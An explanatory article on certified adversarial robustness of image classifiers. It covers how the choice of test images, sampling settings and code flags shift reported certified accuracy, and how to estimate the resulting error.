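# How the choice of test images changes certified-robustness results, and what makes such results reproducible

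## What certified accuracy measures and why it is often measured on few images

Certified accuracy measures how well an image classifier withstands small, deliberately harmful changes to its input. It is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which someone has proved that no change up to a stated size can alter the label. The proofs take a lot of computing time, so researchers often produce them for only a few hundred images and report the result as a figure for the whole dataset. The choice of images and several settings that the percentage does not show affect how reliable the figure is and whether readers can compare it with figures from other papers.

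An attacker can usually change the pixel values of a correctly classified photograph so that a neural network chooses a wrong class but a person would not notice the change. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. Researchers mainly measure its size with one of two norms, and the same number means different things in each. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a limit of 2/255 lets every value move by at most two of its 255 steps. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that an ℓ2 size of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

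### From surviving attacks to proof

Testing a classifier by attacking it takes relatively little computation. Testers run the strongest known attacks on each test image and count the images on which all of them fail. A better attack may later succeed on those images, and many defences have failed this way. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness, explains that attacks overestimate robustness because they may miss a harmful perturbation, while proofs underestimate it because a proof method may fail on an image that is in fact safe.

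The gap between the two can be very large. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained networks on the CIFAR-10 image dataset with many methods and measured each network both ways, at an ℓ∞ size of 2/255. Two of their networks show this gap clearly. One was trained with adversarial training, which shows the network attacked images as it learns. The other was trained with MTL-IBP, a form of certified training, which also trains the network to be easy to prove robust.

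| Training method | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Certified training (MTL-IBP) | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |

The first network does better against attacks, but almost none of its robustness can be proved. Its true robustness is between zero and 72%, and this experiment gives no narrower range. The "about 0%" figure comes from the first ten test images, none of which Mao and colleagues could certify in the 1,000 seconds they allowed for each. Even if those ten had been drawn at random, certifying none of them would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true certifiable share as high as a quarter.

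### The definition

Take $m$ test images with true labels $y_i$. For each, the classifier gives a prediction $\hat y_i$, and a proof method gives a certified radius $R_i$: the perturbation size up to which the prediction provably does not change. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is then

$$\text{CA}(r)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat y_i=y_i \ \text{ and } \ R_i\ge r\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. An image on which the network is wrong counts 0 however stable the wrong answer is, and so does an image on which the proof method gives up. The figure can only fall as $r$ grows. Many proof methods do not return a radius at all; they take one size and answer whether the prediction is stable up to it, which yields a single point of the curve. When Cohen and colleagues wanted radii from a method of this kind, they wrapped it in a binary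 search.

Most test images in this field come from three datasets. MNIST has 10,000 test images, all small grey-scale pictures of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 also has 10,000 test images, which are 32 by 32 pixel colour pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles. ImageNet is far larger and contains full-size photographs in 1,000 classes. Papers on certification use its 50,000 validation images as the test set.

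### Certificates from a verifier

Some certificates come from a verifier, a program that tries to prove, without random sampling, that no perturbation of a given size changes a network's prediction. The network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. For each wrong class, the verifier computes an upper limit on how far that class's score could exceed the true class's score under any permitted perturbation. If all these limits are negative, the true class always scores highest and the image is certified.

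The simplest way to compute these limits is to pass intervals through the network. Mao and colleagues give the example of a network that computes $y = 2-\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$, where both inputs may lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The sum then lies between −2 and 2, the maximum between 0 and 2, and $y$ between 0 and 2. These three steps prove that $y \ge 0$ for infinitely many inputs. But interval arithmetic does not track how quantities depend on one another. It places $x - x$ between −2 and 2, although the result is always zero, and over many layers such slack can exceed the margin that the verifier needs. Modern verifiers therefore use tighter limits and, where these still fail, split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Li and colleagues point out that exact verification is NP-complete, so a method that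 is both exact and fast on every network is unlikely to exist.

A verifier run on one image thus has three possible outcomes: it proves the prediction stable, it finds a perturbation that changes the class, or it stops undecided, often because it has reached a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the annual competition for these programs, in which a typical task consists of one network, one input image, one perturbation size and one time limit. A correct proof or a correct counterexample earns ten points, a timeout earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Certified accuracy makes fewer distinctions, counting both refuted and undecided images as zero, although more time may allow the verifier to certify an undecided image but not one with a valid counterexample.

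### Certificates from randomized smoothing

Verifiers work poorly on networks large enough for ImageNet. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem by certifying a new, "smoothed" classifier built from the network. The smoothed classifier runs the network on many copies of the image with random noise added and returns the most common prediction. The network can have any architecture because the method uses only its predictions.

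Nobody can compute the exact share of noisy copies that a large network would assign to each class, so the certificate has to be based on a sample. Cohen and colleagues' procedure, CERTIFY, uses Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. With their usual settings, it works as follows.

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the guessed class.
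3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound $\underline{p}$ on the true probability that a noisy copy receives this class. The bound (a standard one for proportions, due to Clopper and Pearson) may exceed the true probability with a chance of at most α = 0.001.
4. If $\underline{p}$ is one half or less, abstain.
5. Otherwise return the class and the certified radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

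The second step uses fresh draws because reusing the first 100 would inflate the estimate for a class that led among them by luck. A wrong guess in the first step does little harm, because the guessed class will normally get less than half the votes in the second step and the procedure will abstain.

The radius formula comes from a worst-case argument. Suppose we know only that the network gives the leading class to noisy copies of an image with probability at least $\underline{p}$. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts every noisy copy by δ. Among all networks consistent with that probability bound, the leading class's probability after the shift is lowest for one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift. For that network, it drops to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})-\lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma)$, which exceeds one half exactly when $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is smaller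 than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger ℓ2 radius follows from the vote probabilities alone.

In an invented example, the image is a CIFAR-10 picture of a dog and σ = 0.5. The network labels 91 of the first 100 noisy copies "dog", so "dog" is the guess. It then labels 90,000 of the next 100,000 copies "dog", a share of 0.900 with a lower bound of about 0.897. The inverse normal of 0.897 is about 1.265, and multiplying by σ gives a certified radius of 0.63. The image therefore counts towards certified accuracy at radius 0.5 but not at 0.75. If only 50,300 copies had been labelled "dog", the bound would have been 0.498 and the procedure would have abstained, even though "dog" won a majority. A unanimous vote gives a bound of 0.99993 and a radius of about 1.9, the largest possible with these settings. Accordingly, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet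 results for σ = 0.5 fall from 29% at radius 1.5 to zero at radius 2.0. The drop to zero comes from the finite number of draws, regardless of how robust the classifier really is at that distance.

Unlike a verifier's proof, a smoothing certificate has a small chance, up to α, of being wrong. Cohen and colleagues therefore speak of "approximate" certified accuracy, and they derive a correction that turns the reported figure into a guaranteed lower limit. They call the difference negligible. For a reported 49% on 500 images, their formula gives 48.0% at 99.9% confidence, a drop of one point; on 10,000 images the drop would be about 0.2 points. The correction accounts only for errors caused by random noise sampling, not for whether the 500 images resemble the rest of the dataset.

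### What a full test set costs

Each smoothing certificate takes just over 100,000 runs of the network. In 2019 that took 15 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti graphics card. These timings shaped the field's habits. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent timings for standard smoothing with 100,000 draws on A100 data-centre cards. The totals below are simple multiplication, for one card and one noise level.

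| Timing | Seconds per image | Full test set | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 15 | 42 hours | 2 hours |
| ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 110 | 64 days | 15 hours |
| CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues, 2026 | 9.8 | 27 hours | 1.4 hours |
| ImageNet, Lin and colleagues, 2026 | 123.5 | 71 days | 17 hours |

The ImageNet time has not fallen in seven years. Lin and colleagues used a vision transformer and Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50, so the times are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that faster GPUs alone have not solved the problem. Cohen and colleagues reported ImageNet results for three noise levels, each of which needs its own run, so certifying the full validation set would have taken about 191 days of computing. They certified 500 images instead. On CIFAR-10, they could certify the whole test set and did so.

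The work divides easily among many GPUs, so the obstacle is the total amount of computation more than the waiting time. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still identifies the sampling as the main limitation of smoothing. Several groups have looked for shortcuts. In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network to predict the outcome of the vote in a single pass, after a calibration step that keeps the predicted radii conservative. They estimate that it takes roughly 100,000 queries to save as much computation as the preparation uses. The method therefore suits a system in daily use much better than a single measurement of a test set, since the CIFAR-10 test set and the ImageNet validation set together hold only 60,000 images.

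Computation time also limits how many images verifiers can test. The time per image varies widely, and hard images use the full time limit. At the 1,000 seconds per image that Mao and colleagues allowed, 10,000 CIFAR-10 images could take up to 116 days. The verification competition caps the total time at six hours for most of its benchmarks. One of these, built on CIFAR-100, has 100 randomly selected images for each of two networks, with 100 seconds per image.

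### The choices behind one percentage

Cohen and colleagues' best-known result is a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which means that about 245 of 500 images passed. The 500 were every 100th image of the validation set, and a different selection rule would have picked different images. The classifier was a ResNet-50 trained with noise of σ = 0.25, and a second training run would have produced a slightly different network. For each image, the method used 100 noise samples to guess the class and 100,000 to count how often the classifier predicted it, with a failure probability of 0.001. Fewer samples would have meant smaller radii. If a verifier had produced the certificates, the result would also have depended on which verifier was used and on its time limit.

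Some of these choices change the result a lot. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, the same method certifies 0% of images with σ = 0.12, 42% with σ = 0.25, 43% with σ = 0.50 and 34% with σ = 1.00. The scale of the pixel values also matters, because the radius is measured in the same units as the pixels. To compare smoothing with older methods, Cohen and colleagues rescaled the images as those methods required, and they warn that the CIFAR-10 radii in one of these comparisons do not match the radii elsewhere in their paper. In that comparison they certified all 10,000 test images for smoothing but only every fourth image for the rival method, so the two curves on the chart use different sets of images.

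## Which test images get certified

Researchers who cannot certify the full test set use one of four rules to pick part of it. In the table below, the test images are numbered 0 to 9,999 in the order a program loads them, and the limit is 500 certificates.

| Rule | Images certified | What the rule assumes about the order |
|---|---|---|
| Full test set | All 10,000, at 20 times the budget | Nothing |
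| Contiguous subset | 0 to 499 | Neighbouring images are no more alike than distant ones |
| Strided subset | 0, 20, 40 and so on up to 9,980 | No pattern in the order repeats in step with the stride |
| Random subset | 500 numbers from a generator with a recorded seed | Nothing |

If a dataset has been thoroughly shuffled, its first 500 images are equivalent to a random sample of 500 and have the same sampling error. But if it is sorted by class, source or difficulty, the first 500 can differ systematically from the rest, which biases the result. Repeating the run reproduces this bias, and the usual formula for sampling error does not include it. Certifying more images in order reduces the bias only once the run reaches kinds of image that the first 500 lack.

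A strided subset works well on a sorted dataset because it takes images from every part of the file. It can fail when the order is periodic. If a dataset cycled through ten classes in a fixed sequence, every 20th image would belong to the same class, while a stride of 21 would visit all ten. A random subset is safe in both cases, but others can reproduce it only if they have the image numbers, or the seed and the exact program that used it.

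### ImageNet in class order

The ImageNet validation set has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. The code that Cohen and colleagues released with their 2019 paper reads these images from one folder per class, in folder order. Images 0 to 49 therefore belong to class 0, images 50 to 99 to class 1, and so on.

Write $a_c$ for the share of class $c$ that a method can certify. The full validation set gives the average over all classes, while the first 500 images give the average over the first ten:

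$$\text{full set: } \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{c=0}^{999}a_c \qquad\qquad \text{first 500: } \frac{1}{10}\sum_{c=0}^{9}a_c$$

Those ten classes are seven kinds of fish and three kinds of bird. Even the first 5,000 images would contain no mammals or man-made objects.

Cohen and colleagues used every 100th image. A step of 100 skips one class each time, so the subset holds one image from each even-numbered class and none from the odd-numbered ones. The labels in their released records confirm this, running 0, 2, 4, up to 998. The subset covers far more classes than the first 500 images would. It also covers more than a random draw of 500, which would include only about 395 classes because some would repeat. Results on the subset would be misleading only if odd and even classes differed systematically. There is no obvious reason why they would, since related classes often sit side by side in the ImageNet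 list and a step of 100 tends to take one of each pair. A step of 50 would remove the doubt by taking one image from every class, but it would double the number of images to certify.

The order of the images is related to their difficulty. In the released record for σ = 0.25, 117 of the first 200 images (58%) are certified at radius 0.5, compared with 94 of the next 227 (41%). All but one of the classes in the first group are animals, while the second group is mostly objects.

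That record stops at image 42,600, after 427 images, although Cohen and colleagues report 500 in the paper. Because the dataset is sorted by class, the missing images remove all 73 sampled classes from 854 to 998. In a shuffled dataset, they would only make the sample smaller. In the record, 211 of the 427 images (49.4%) pass at radius 0.5, which happens to agree with the paper's 49%. One of the released analysis scripts similarly keeps only the first 450 rows of each ImageNet prediction file, which leaves out the last 50 sampled classes.

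"The first 500 ImageNet images" is also ambiguous because it depends on how the files are ordered. The validation images come in a single folder, numbered in shuffled order. Someone who takes the first 500 files from that folder gets a fair sample. Someone who first sorts the files into class folders, as most training code requires, gets only fish and birds.

### MNIST has two different halves

MNIST's digits come from US Census Bureau employees, whose handwriting is tidy, and high-school students, whose handwriting is harder to read. Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Christopher Burges state on their web page for the dataset that each group supplied half of the 10,000 test images, and that the first 5,000 are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000.

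Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou checked this in *Cold Case* (2019) by tracing each MNIST digit to its original form and writer. They found that the two halves are in the opposite order. The first 5,001 test images appear to be a random selection of the students' digits, and the remaining 4,999 are consecutive digits written by fewer than 50 Census Bureau employees.

According to both accounts, a contiguous subset of MNIST comes from one population of writers. They differ on the direction of the bias, and the later account deserves more weight because it rests on matching individual images. According to it, the first 500 or 1,000 test images are harder than the test set as a whole, so certified accuracy measured on them will tend to be too low, and a reader who trusted the web page would adjust in the wrong direction. Taking every 20th image avoids this bias because it selects about 250 images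 from each half. A run of consecutive images from the second half would give a less precise estimate than you would expect from its size, because neighbouring digits there often share a writer.

### CIFAR-10 looks shuffled

According to Alex Krizhevsky's description of CIFAR-10, the test file holds 1,000 randomly selected images from each class. The description mentions a random order only for the training files, so the order of the test images has to be checked.

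Cohen and colleagues' released records allow a partial check, since they list the index, true label, prediction and radius of every 20th test image. The labels change almost from one line to the next (the first ten are 3, 7, 4, 7, 8, 4, 8, 6, 2 and 0), whereas a file sorted by class would have long blocks of the same label. The 500 images include between 46 and 56 from each class. In a random draw, these counts would typically vary by six or seven around 50, so the classes are at least as evenly represented as they would be by chance.

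Images later in the CIFAR-10 test file are about as hard to certify as earlier ones. With σ = 0.25, 109 of the first 250 recorded images are certified at radius 0.5, and 105 of the last 250. These counts come from only one network, and the recorded images are 20 places apart, so small clusters of similar neighbours would not show up. Still, the counts make a large bias from taking the first 500 or 1,000 images unlikely.

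A fair rule for choosing test images can still pick a hard set. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) certified 200 CIFAR-10 images for the main results in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, which presents a smoothing method that adapts to each image. They later repeated part of the work on 500 images and on all 10,000, and found that the 200 had been harder, with accuracies about two points lower. The drop appeared for all three methods they compared. This doesn't show that the selection was biased, because all three were tested on the same 200 images and one unlucky draw would have lowered all their accuracies.

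### The 2019 paper and its released code

Cohen and colleagues state twice in their paper that they certified the full CIFAR-10 test set, but the commands in their released code for repeating the experiments use only every 20th image. The example command for new users does the same, and the per-image records that come with the code cover 500 images each. Lyu and colleagues noticed the mismatch when their own results for the 2019 method came out lower than the published ones.

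The paper's appendix and the released code each contain a table of CIFAR-10 results, and the two would agree if they came from the same run. In the table below, each column after the first is for one radius. Each cell gives the certified accuracy in per cent, first from the paper and then from the released summary.

| Noise level | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
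| σ = 0.12 | 60 / 59 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 61 / 60 | 42 / 43 | 25 / 27 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| σ = 0.50 | 55 / 55 | 43 / 41 | 32 / 32 | 22 / 23 | 14 / 15 | 8 / 9 |
| σ = 1.00 | 41 / 39 | 34 / 34 | 28 / 28 | 22 / 22 | 17 / 17 | 14 / 14 |

Nine of the 16 non-zero entries differ, by one or two points, and not always in the same direction.

The radii themselves give stronger evidence of separate runs. A unanimous vote of all $n$ noisy copies gives the largest possible radius:

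$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\alpha^{1/n}\right).$$

With the paper's settings, α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 0.25 is 0.953. But dozens of images in the released CIFAR-10 record for σ = 0.25 have a radius of 0.978, which is exactly what the formula gives for α = 0.01. The next two values in the record, 0.955 and 0.941, are the radii the same α would give if one or two samples were classified differently from the rest. The largest radius is the same multiple of σ in the record for σ = 0.50 and in the ImageNet record for σ = 0.25. The released record also shows about 150 seconds per ImageNet image, while the paper reports 110.

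So at least some of the released records come from a run with a failure probability (α) ten times as large as the paper's. That alone does not explain why the two tables differ, because a larger α slightly increases every radius and can only raise the released figures, yet several of them are lower than the paper's. At σ = 0.50 and radius 0.5, for example, the figure is 43% in the paper and 41% in the released summary. Even allowing for rounding, at least six of the 500 images would have to cross the threshold to produce that gap. Fresh noise typically moves a radius of this size by about 0.002, and only four correctly classified images in the record lie within 0.01 of the threshold. The paper's figure must therefore come from different images, a different trained network, or both.

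Cohen and colleagues most likely did certify all 10,000 images, in a later run whose records they did not release. One would expect gaps of one or two points between results on 500 images and results on the full test set. But a retrained network could produce similar gaps, and the released files are not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

The smaller subset appears to explain only part of why Lyu and colleagues got lower results, although they attribute the difference to it. They retrained the 2019 method with its original training settings. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier was right on 70.7% of their 200 images and 73.7% of the full test set, compared with 77% in the 2019 paper. Using every image closed about half of the gap.

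The released command for certifying the network trained with σ = 0.12 mistakenly sets σ = 0.25, then saves the output under a name that ends in 0.12. The published certified accuracy of zero at radius 0.5 fits certification at σ = 0.12, where no image can reach that radius, so Cohen and colleagues probably ran a different command. Anyone who copies the released command will certify the network at σ = 0.25 instead.

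### Two flags that are easy to misread

The certification script has two options for choosing images. "--skip" sets the stride, and "--max" has the description "stop after this many examples". For each image number `i`, the script makes two checks before it certifies anything:

```
if i % skip != 0: continue
if i == max: break
```

The first line skips every image whose index is not a multiple of the stride. The second ends the run when the index equals the maximum. The maximum is therefore a position in the dataset, and the script does not count the images it certifies.

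The description is accurate only with the default stride of 1, when position and count are the same. A user who wants 500 CIFAR-10 images and sets a stride of 20 with a maximum of 500 gets only 25 images, numbered 0, 20, 40 and so on up to 480. The output file looks normal apart from its length. In the released record for σ = 0.25, 12 of those 25 images pass at radius 0.5, so this user would report 48%, while all 500 images give 43%.

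A maximum of 510 instead makes the script certify all 500 images of the stride. Since 510 is not a multiple of 20, the first check skips image 510 before the second check can stop the script there, and the script continues to the end of the dataset. Changing the maximum from 500 to 510 therefore multiplies the computing time by 20.

On ImageNet, the mistake also reduces the number of classes tested. A stride of 100 with a maximum of 500 selects five images, one each from classes 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 (four kinds of fish and a hen), out of 1,000 classes.

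A run of $M$ images with stride $k$ needs a maximum of $M \times k$ and covers only the first $M \times k$ positions in the test set. For example, a run of 100 CIFAR-10 images with a stride of 20 needs a maximum of 2,000, which leaves out the last 8,000 test images. Leaving the maximum unset and raising the stride to 100 also gives 100 images, but spreads them over the whole test set. The companion script for prediction contains the same two checks, so all of this applies to it too. Counting the lines of the output file and looking at the first and last image numbers is enough to catch all of these errors.

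### What papers certify

The size of the test subset depends on how many experiments are run as much as on how long each one takes. Lyu and colleagues compared five methods on CIFAR-10 at 24 combinations of image size and noise level, and trained each three times, for a total of 360 networks. Plain smoothing took about 12 seconds per image on an A100 GPU. At that speed, certifying the full test set for all 360 networks would take 500 days on one GPU, while certifying 200 images for each network would take ten days. Their own method needs about 26 seconds per image, so the true totals are higher.

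The table lists some of the choices made in the works discussed so far.

| Work | Dataset | Images | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, paper | CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | Full test set |
| Cohen and colleagues, released code | CIFAR-10 | 500 | Every 20th |
| Cohen and colleagues, rival method | CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | Every fourth |
| Cohen and colleagues, paper | ImageNet | 500 | Every 100th |
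| Lyu and colleagues, main results | CIFAR-10 | 200 | A fixed subset |
| Lyu and colleagues, check of subset size | CIFAR-10 | 500 and 10,000 | The released code's 500, then the full test set |
| Mao and colleagues, adversarially trained network | CIFAR-10 | 10 | First ten |
| Ladner and colleagues, one competition benchmark | CIFAR-100 | 100 per network | Random |

CIFAR-10 results alone use four different subset sizes, from ten images to 2,500, as well as the full test set. Subsets of the same size can also contain different images. On CIFAR-10, "500 images" could mean the first 500, every 20th image or a random draw, and all three should give similar results because the dataset appears to be shuffled. When ImageNet is sorted by class, the first 500 images cover ten classes, 500 evenly spaced images cover 500 classes, and a random 500 cover about 395.

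## How far the choice of images moves the result

Even choosing test images at random leaves some error. Two people who each draw 500 random images from the same test set and certify the same network will usually report different percentages, because one of them happens to draw more easy images. A standard formula gives the typical size of this error, but papers on certification rarely report it. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness and found no confidence interval or other estimate of uncertainty in any of them.

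### The standard error

Suppose a test set has $M$ images and a method can certify a share $p$ of them. Someone draws $m$ of the images at random, without repeats, and reports the certified share among those. The standard error is the typical distance between that figure and $p$:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\cdot\frac{M-m}{M-1}}$$

To derive it, score each image 1 if the method certifies it and 0 if not. The score of one randomly drawn image has variance $p(1-p)$. If the draws were independent, averaging $m$ of them would divide this variance by $m$, which gives the first factor. But an easy image cannot come up twice, so drawing one makes the remaining images slightly harder on average. Any two draws therefore have a small negative covariance $c$. Its value follows from the extreme case of drawing all $M$ images. The total score is then always $pM$, so its variance is zero:

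$$0=M\,p(1-p)+M(M-1)\,c \quad\Rightarrow\quad c=-\frac{p(1-p)}{M-1}$$

For $m$ draws, the variance of the average is $\left[m\,p(1-p)+m(m-1)\,c\right]/m^2$, which simplifies to the expression under the root.

The second factor makes the error zero when $m=M$, because someone who certifies every test image knows the full test set's figure exactly. Often, though, a claim is broader than the test set. "This method certifies 60% of such images" also covers images that nobody has collected yet, and the 10,000 test images are only a sample of all such images. For such a claim, the second factor drops out and the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/m}$, which is still about half a percentage point after certifying all 10,000.

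The table gives both errors in percentage points for $p=0.6$ and $M=10{,}000$. The last column is 1.96 standard errors, and about 95% of random subsets stay within that distance.

| Images certified | Standard error, full test set | Standard error, all possible images | 95% margin, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.9 | 4.9 | ±9.6 |
| 200 | 3.4 | 3.5 | ±6.7 |
| 500 | 2.1 | 2.2 | ±4.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 1.5 | ±2.9 |
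| 5,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | ±1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The errors for the two targets hardly differ until the subset is a sizeable part of the test set. The smaller error is the right one for predicting the result of a complete run or checking a published full-set figure, while the larger one applies to claims that one method is better than another in general.

For small subsets, halving the error takes four times as many images. Getting within one point of the full CIFAR-10 figure at 95% confidence takes about 4,800 images, nearly half the test set, while a margin of five points takes about 360. The error is largest at $p=0.5$ and changes little nearby, so the table is a good guide for certified accuracies between about 35% and 65%. At 10% or 90%, the errors are about 40% smaller.

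Cohen and colleagues reported 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet, measured on 500 of 50,000 images. The standard error is 2.2 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 45% to 53%. Their correction for noise sampling lowers the 49% by only one point, at 99.9% confidence. Correcting for the choice of images at the same confidence would lower it by almost seven points, to about 42%.

That allowance is probably a little too large. The formula assumes that images are drawn at random, so chance also decides which classes appear. Cohen and colleagues took every 100th image, which gave them exactly one image from each of 500 classes and removed most of that chance variation. If certified accuracy varied across classes with a standard deviation of 25 points, for example, the standard error would be about 1.9 points instead of 2.2.

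### The same networks on 200, 500 and 10,000 images

Few published experiments measure this error directly, because doing so requires running certification on the full test set as well as the subset. Lyu and colleagues measured it in an appendix to their paper on adaptive randomized smoothing (ARS). They compared three approaches on ordinary CIFAR-10 images: standard smoothing with the 2019 training settings, standard smoothing with settings they had tuned themselves, and ARS. For each approach, they trained three networks at each of four noise levels, 36 in total, and then ran the certification procedure on 200, 500 and 10,000 images.

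The figures below are certified accuracies at radius 0, meaning the percentage of images for which the procedure returned the right class and did not abstain. Each is the mean of three networks, with the standard deviation across them in brackets.

| Noise level | Images | Standard, 2019 settings | Standard, tuned | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 200 | 77.2 (2.7) | 79.0 (0.7) | 78.5 (0.7) |
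| | 500 | 79.6 (2.1) | 82.1 (0.4) | 82.3 (1.1) |
| | 10,000 | 80.3 (0.6) | 82.7 (0.6) | 83.4 (0.5) |
| σ = 0.25 | 200 | 70.7 (3.7) | 70.6 (1.0) | 72.6 (0.9) |
| | 500 | 72.4 (2.6) | 75.6 (0.9) | 75.9 (0.9) |
| | 10,000 | 73.7 (2.6) | 77.2 (0.2) | 77.7 (0.1) |
| σ = 0.50 | 200 | 62.0 (0.4) | 63.6 (2.0) | 64.0 (1.4) |
| | 500 | 63.1 (0.7) | 65.2 (0.9) | 65.9 (0.7) |
| | 10,000 | 64.3 (0.5) | 66.1 (0.3) | 67.9 (0.3) |
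| σ = 1.00 | 200 | 45.0 (1.5) | 48.0 (0.7) | 49.3 (0.6) |
| | 500 | 45.9 (1.6) | 49.1 (0.4) | 50.5 (0.8) |
| | 10,000 | 46.8 (1.7) | 50.0 (0.5) | 51.5 (0.4) |

All 12 figures are lower on the 200 images than on the full test set, by 1.8 to 6.6 points and by 3.4 on average. Lyu and colleagues put the difference at about two points, but that fits the comparison with 500 images, where the average gap is 2.3 points. Those 500 images, the every-20th subset from the 2019 code, were also slightly harder than the full set, since all 12 figures are higher on the full set, by 1.2 points on average.

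These gaps are about as large as the formula predicts. For 200 images, it gives standard errors between 2.6 and 3.5 points, depending on the accuracy. Eleven of the 12 gaps are smaller than two standard errors. The exception is the tuned baseline at σ = 0.25, where the gap of 6.6 points is 2.2 standard errors. The formula slightly overestimates the error here, because each figure averages three networks that do not agree on every image, and averaging removes part of the error. The gaps from 500 images are all smaller than one standard error.

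All 12 figures came out low, but they share the same 200 images, so this is closer to one unlucky draw than to 12. With independent samples, the chance of it happening would be one in 4,096. The average gap of 3.4 points is about one standard error if all the networks give the same result on each image, and somewhat more if they do not.

In their paper, Lyu and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 200 images. They may have taken the first 200 of the every-20th subset, though the per-image records from 2019 give mild evidence against this. At σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' network classified 154 of those 200 images correctly (77.0%) and 374 of all 500 (74.8%), so the first 200 were slightly easier than the rest, at least for that network. Since the CIFAR-10 test file looks shuffled, most simple selection rules would have given a subset no worse than a random one.

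### What a hard subset does to a comparison

At σ = 0.12, the tuned baseline beats ARS by 79.0% to 78.5% on 200 images, but ARS leads by 83.4% to 82.7% on 10,000 images. The baseline's half-point lead is a difference of three verdicts out of 600 (three networks times 200 images), too few to show that it is the better method.

The subset also hid a larger difference. At σ = 0.25, tuning the training settings seems to have no effect on 200 images, where the two versions of standard smoothing score 70.7% and 70.6%. On the full test set, the tuned version scores 3.5 points higher. Lyu and colleagues write that their settings help by about three points consistently at all subset sizes, but this does not hold here.

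Differences between methods are otherwise steadier than the accuracies. ARS's lead over the tuned baseline changes by at most 1.5 points between 200 and 10,000 images, while the accuracies change by up to 6.6 points. Both methods are tested on the same hard images, so much of the error from the choice of images cancels when one accuracy is subtracted from the other. A paired comparison takes advantage of this.

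Whether 200 images are enough depends on the size of the effect. The paper's main experiment pastes CIFAR-10 images onto larger backgrounds. At 96 by 96 pixels and σ = 1.0, ARS scores 56.3% and the best competing method scores 41.3%. Even if the two methods had been tested on separate draws of 200 images, the standard error of the difference would be 4.9 points, so the 15-point lead is convincing.

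For ordinary 32 by 32 images, the same sample of 200 is too small to support the conclusions drawn from it. Lyu and colleagues report that a simpler method, which learns one fixed mask for all images, does slightly better than ARS at this size. They suggest that CIFAR-10 pictures contain too little irrelevant background for ARS to discard. That may be right, but the fixed mask leads by 1.3 points at σ = 0.25, or about eight verdicts out of 600, and ARS leads by two points at σ = 1.0. The check on 10,000 images did not include the fixed mask, so the two methods may not differ in accuracy at all.

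### Why training more networks does not reveal the error

Some papers do report a spread: they train several networks with different seeds and give the standard deviation of the results. This measures a different error. The figure for the network with training seed $s$ can be split into four parts:

$$\hat p_s = p + a_s + b + c_s$$

Here $p$ is the average accuracy of such networks on the full test set, and $a_s$ is how far this network is above or below that average. The shift $b$ arises because the chosen images are easier or harder than the full test set for all the networks, and $c_s$ covers images that happen to suit this network in particular. A standard deviation over seeds reflects $a_s$ and $c_s$ but not $b$, which is the same for every seed. Training 100 networks would make the averages of $a_s$ and $c_s$ very small but would not change $b$.

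The standard deviation across networks can be misleading when they are tested on only a few images. The three networks of the tuned baseline at σ = 0.25 average 77.2% on the full test set with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, so they are almost equally good. On 200 images they average 70.6% with a standard deviation of 1.0 point, which is much smaller than the 6.6-point difference from the full-test-set average.

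Lyu and colleagues shade a band of one standard deviation over seeds around the curves in their charts. If the bands covered the error from choosing images, most of them would contain the full-set result. For the 12 results on 200 images in the table, the full-set mean falls within one standard deviation in only one case and within two in only four. With three seeds, the standard deviations are only rough estimates of the variation from $a_s$ and $c_s$, and they leave out $b$.

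Estimating $b$ requires variation between images. Two methods work with a single network: applying the standard-error formula, or splitting the certified images into groups and comparing the groups.

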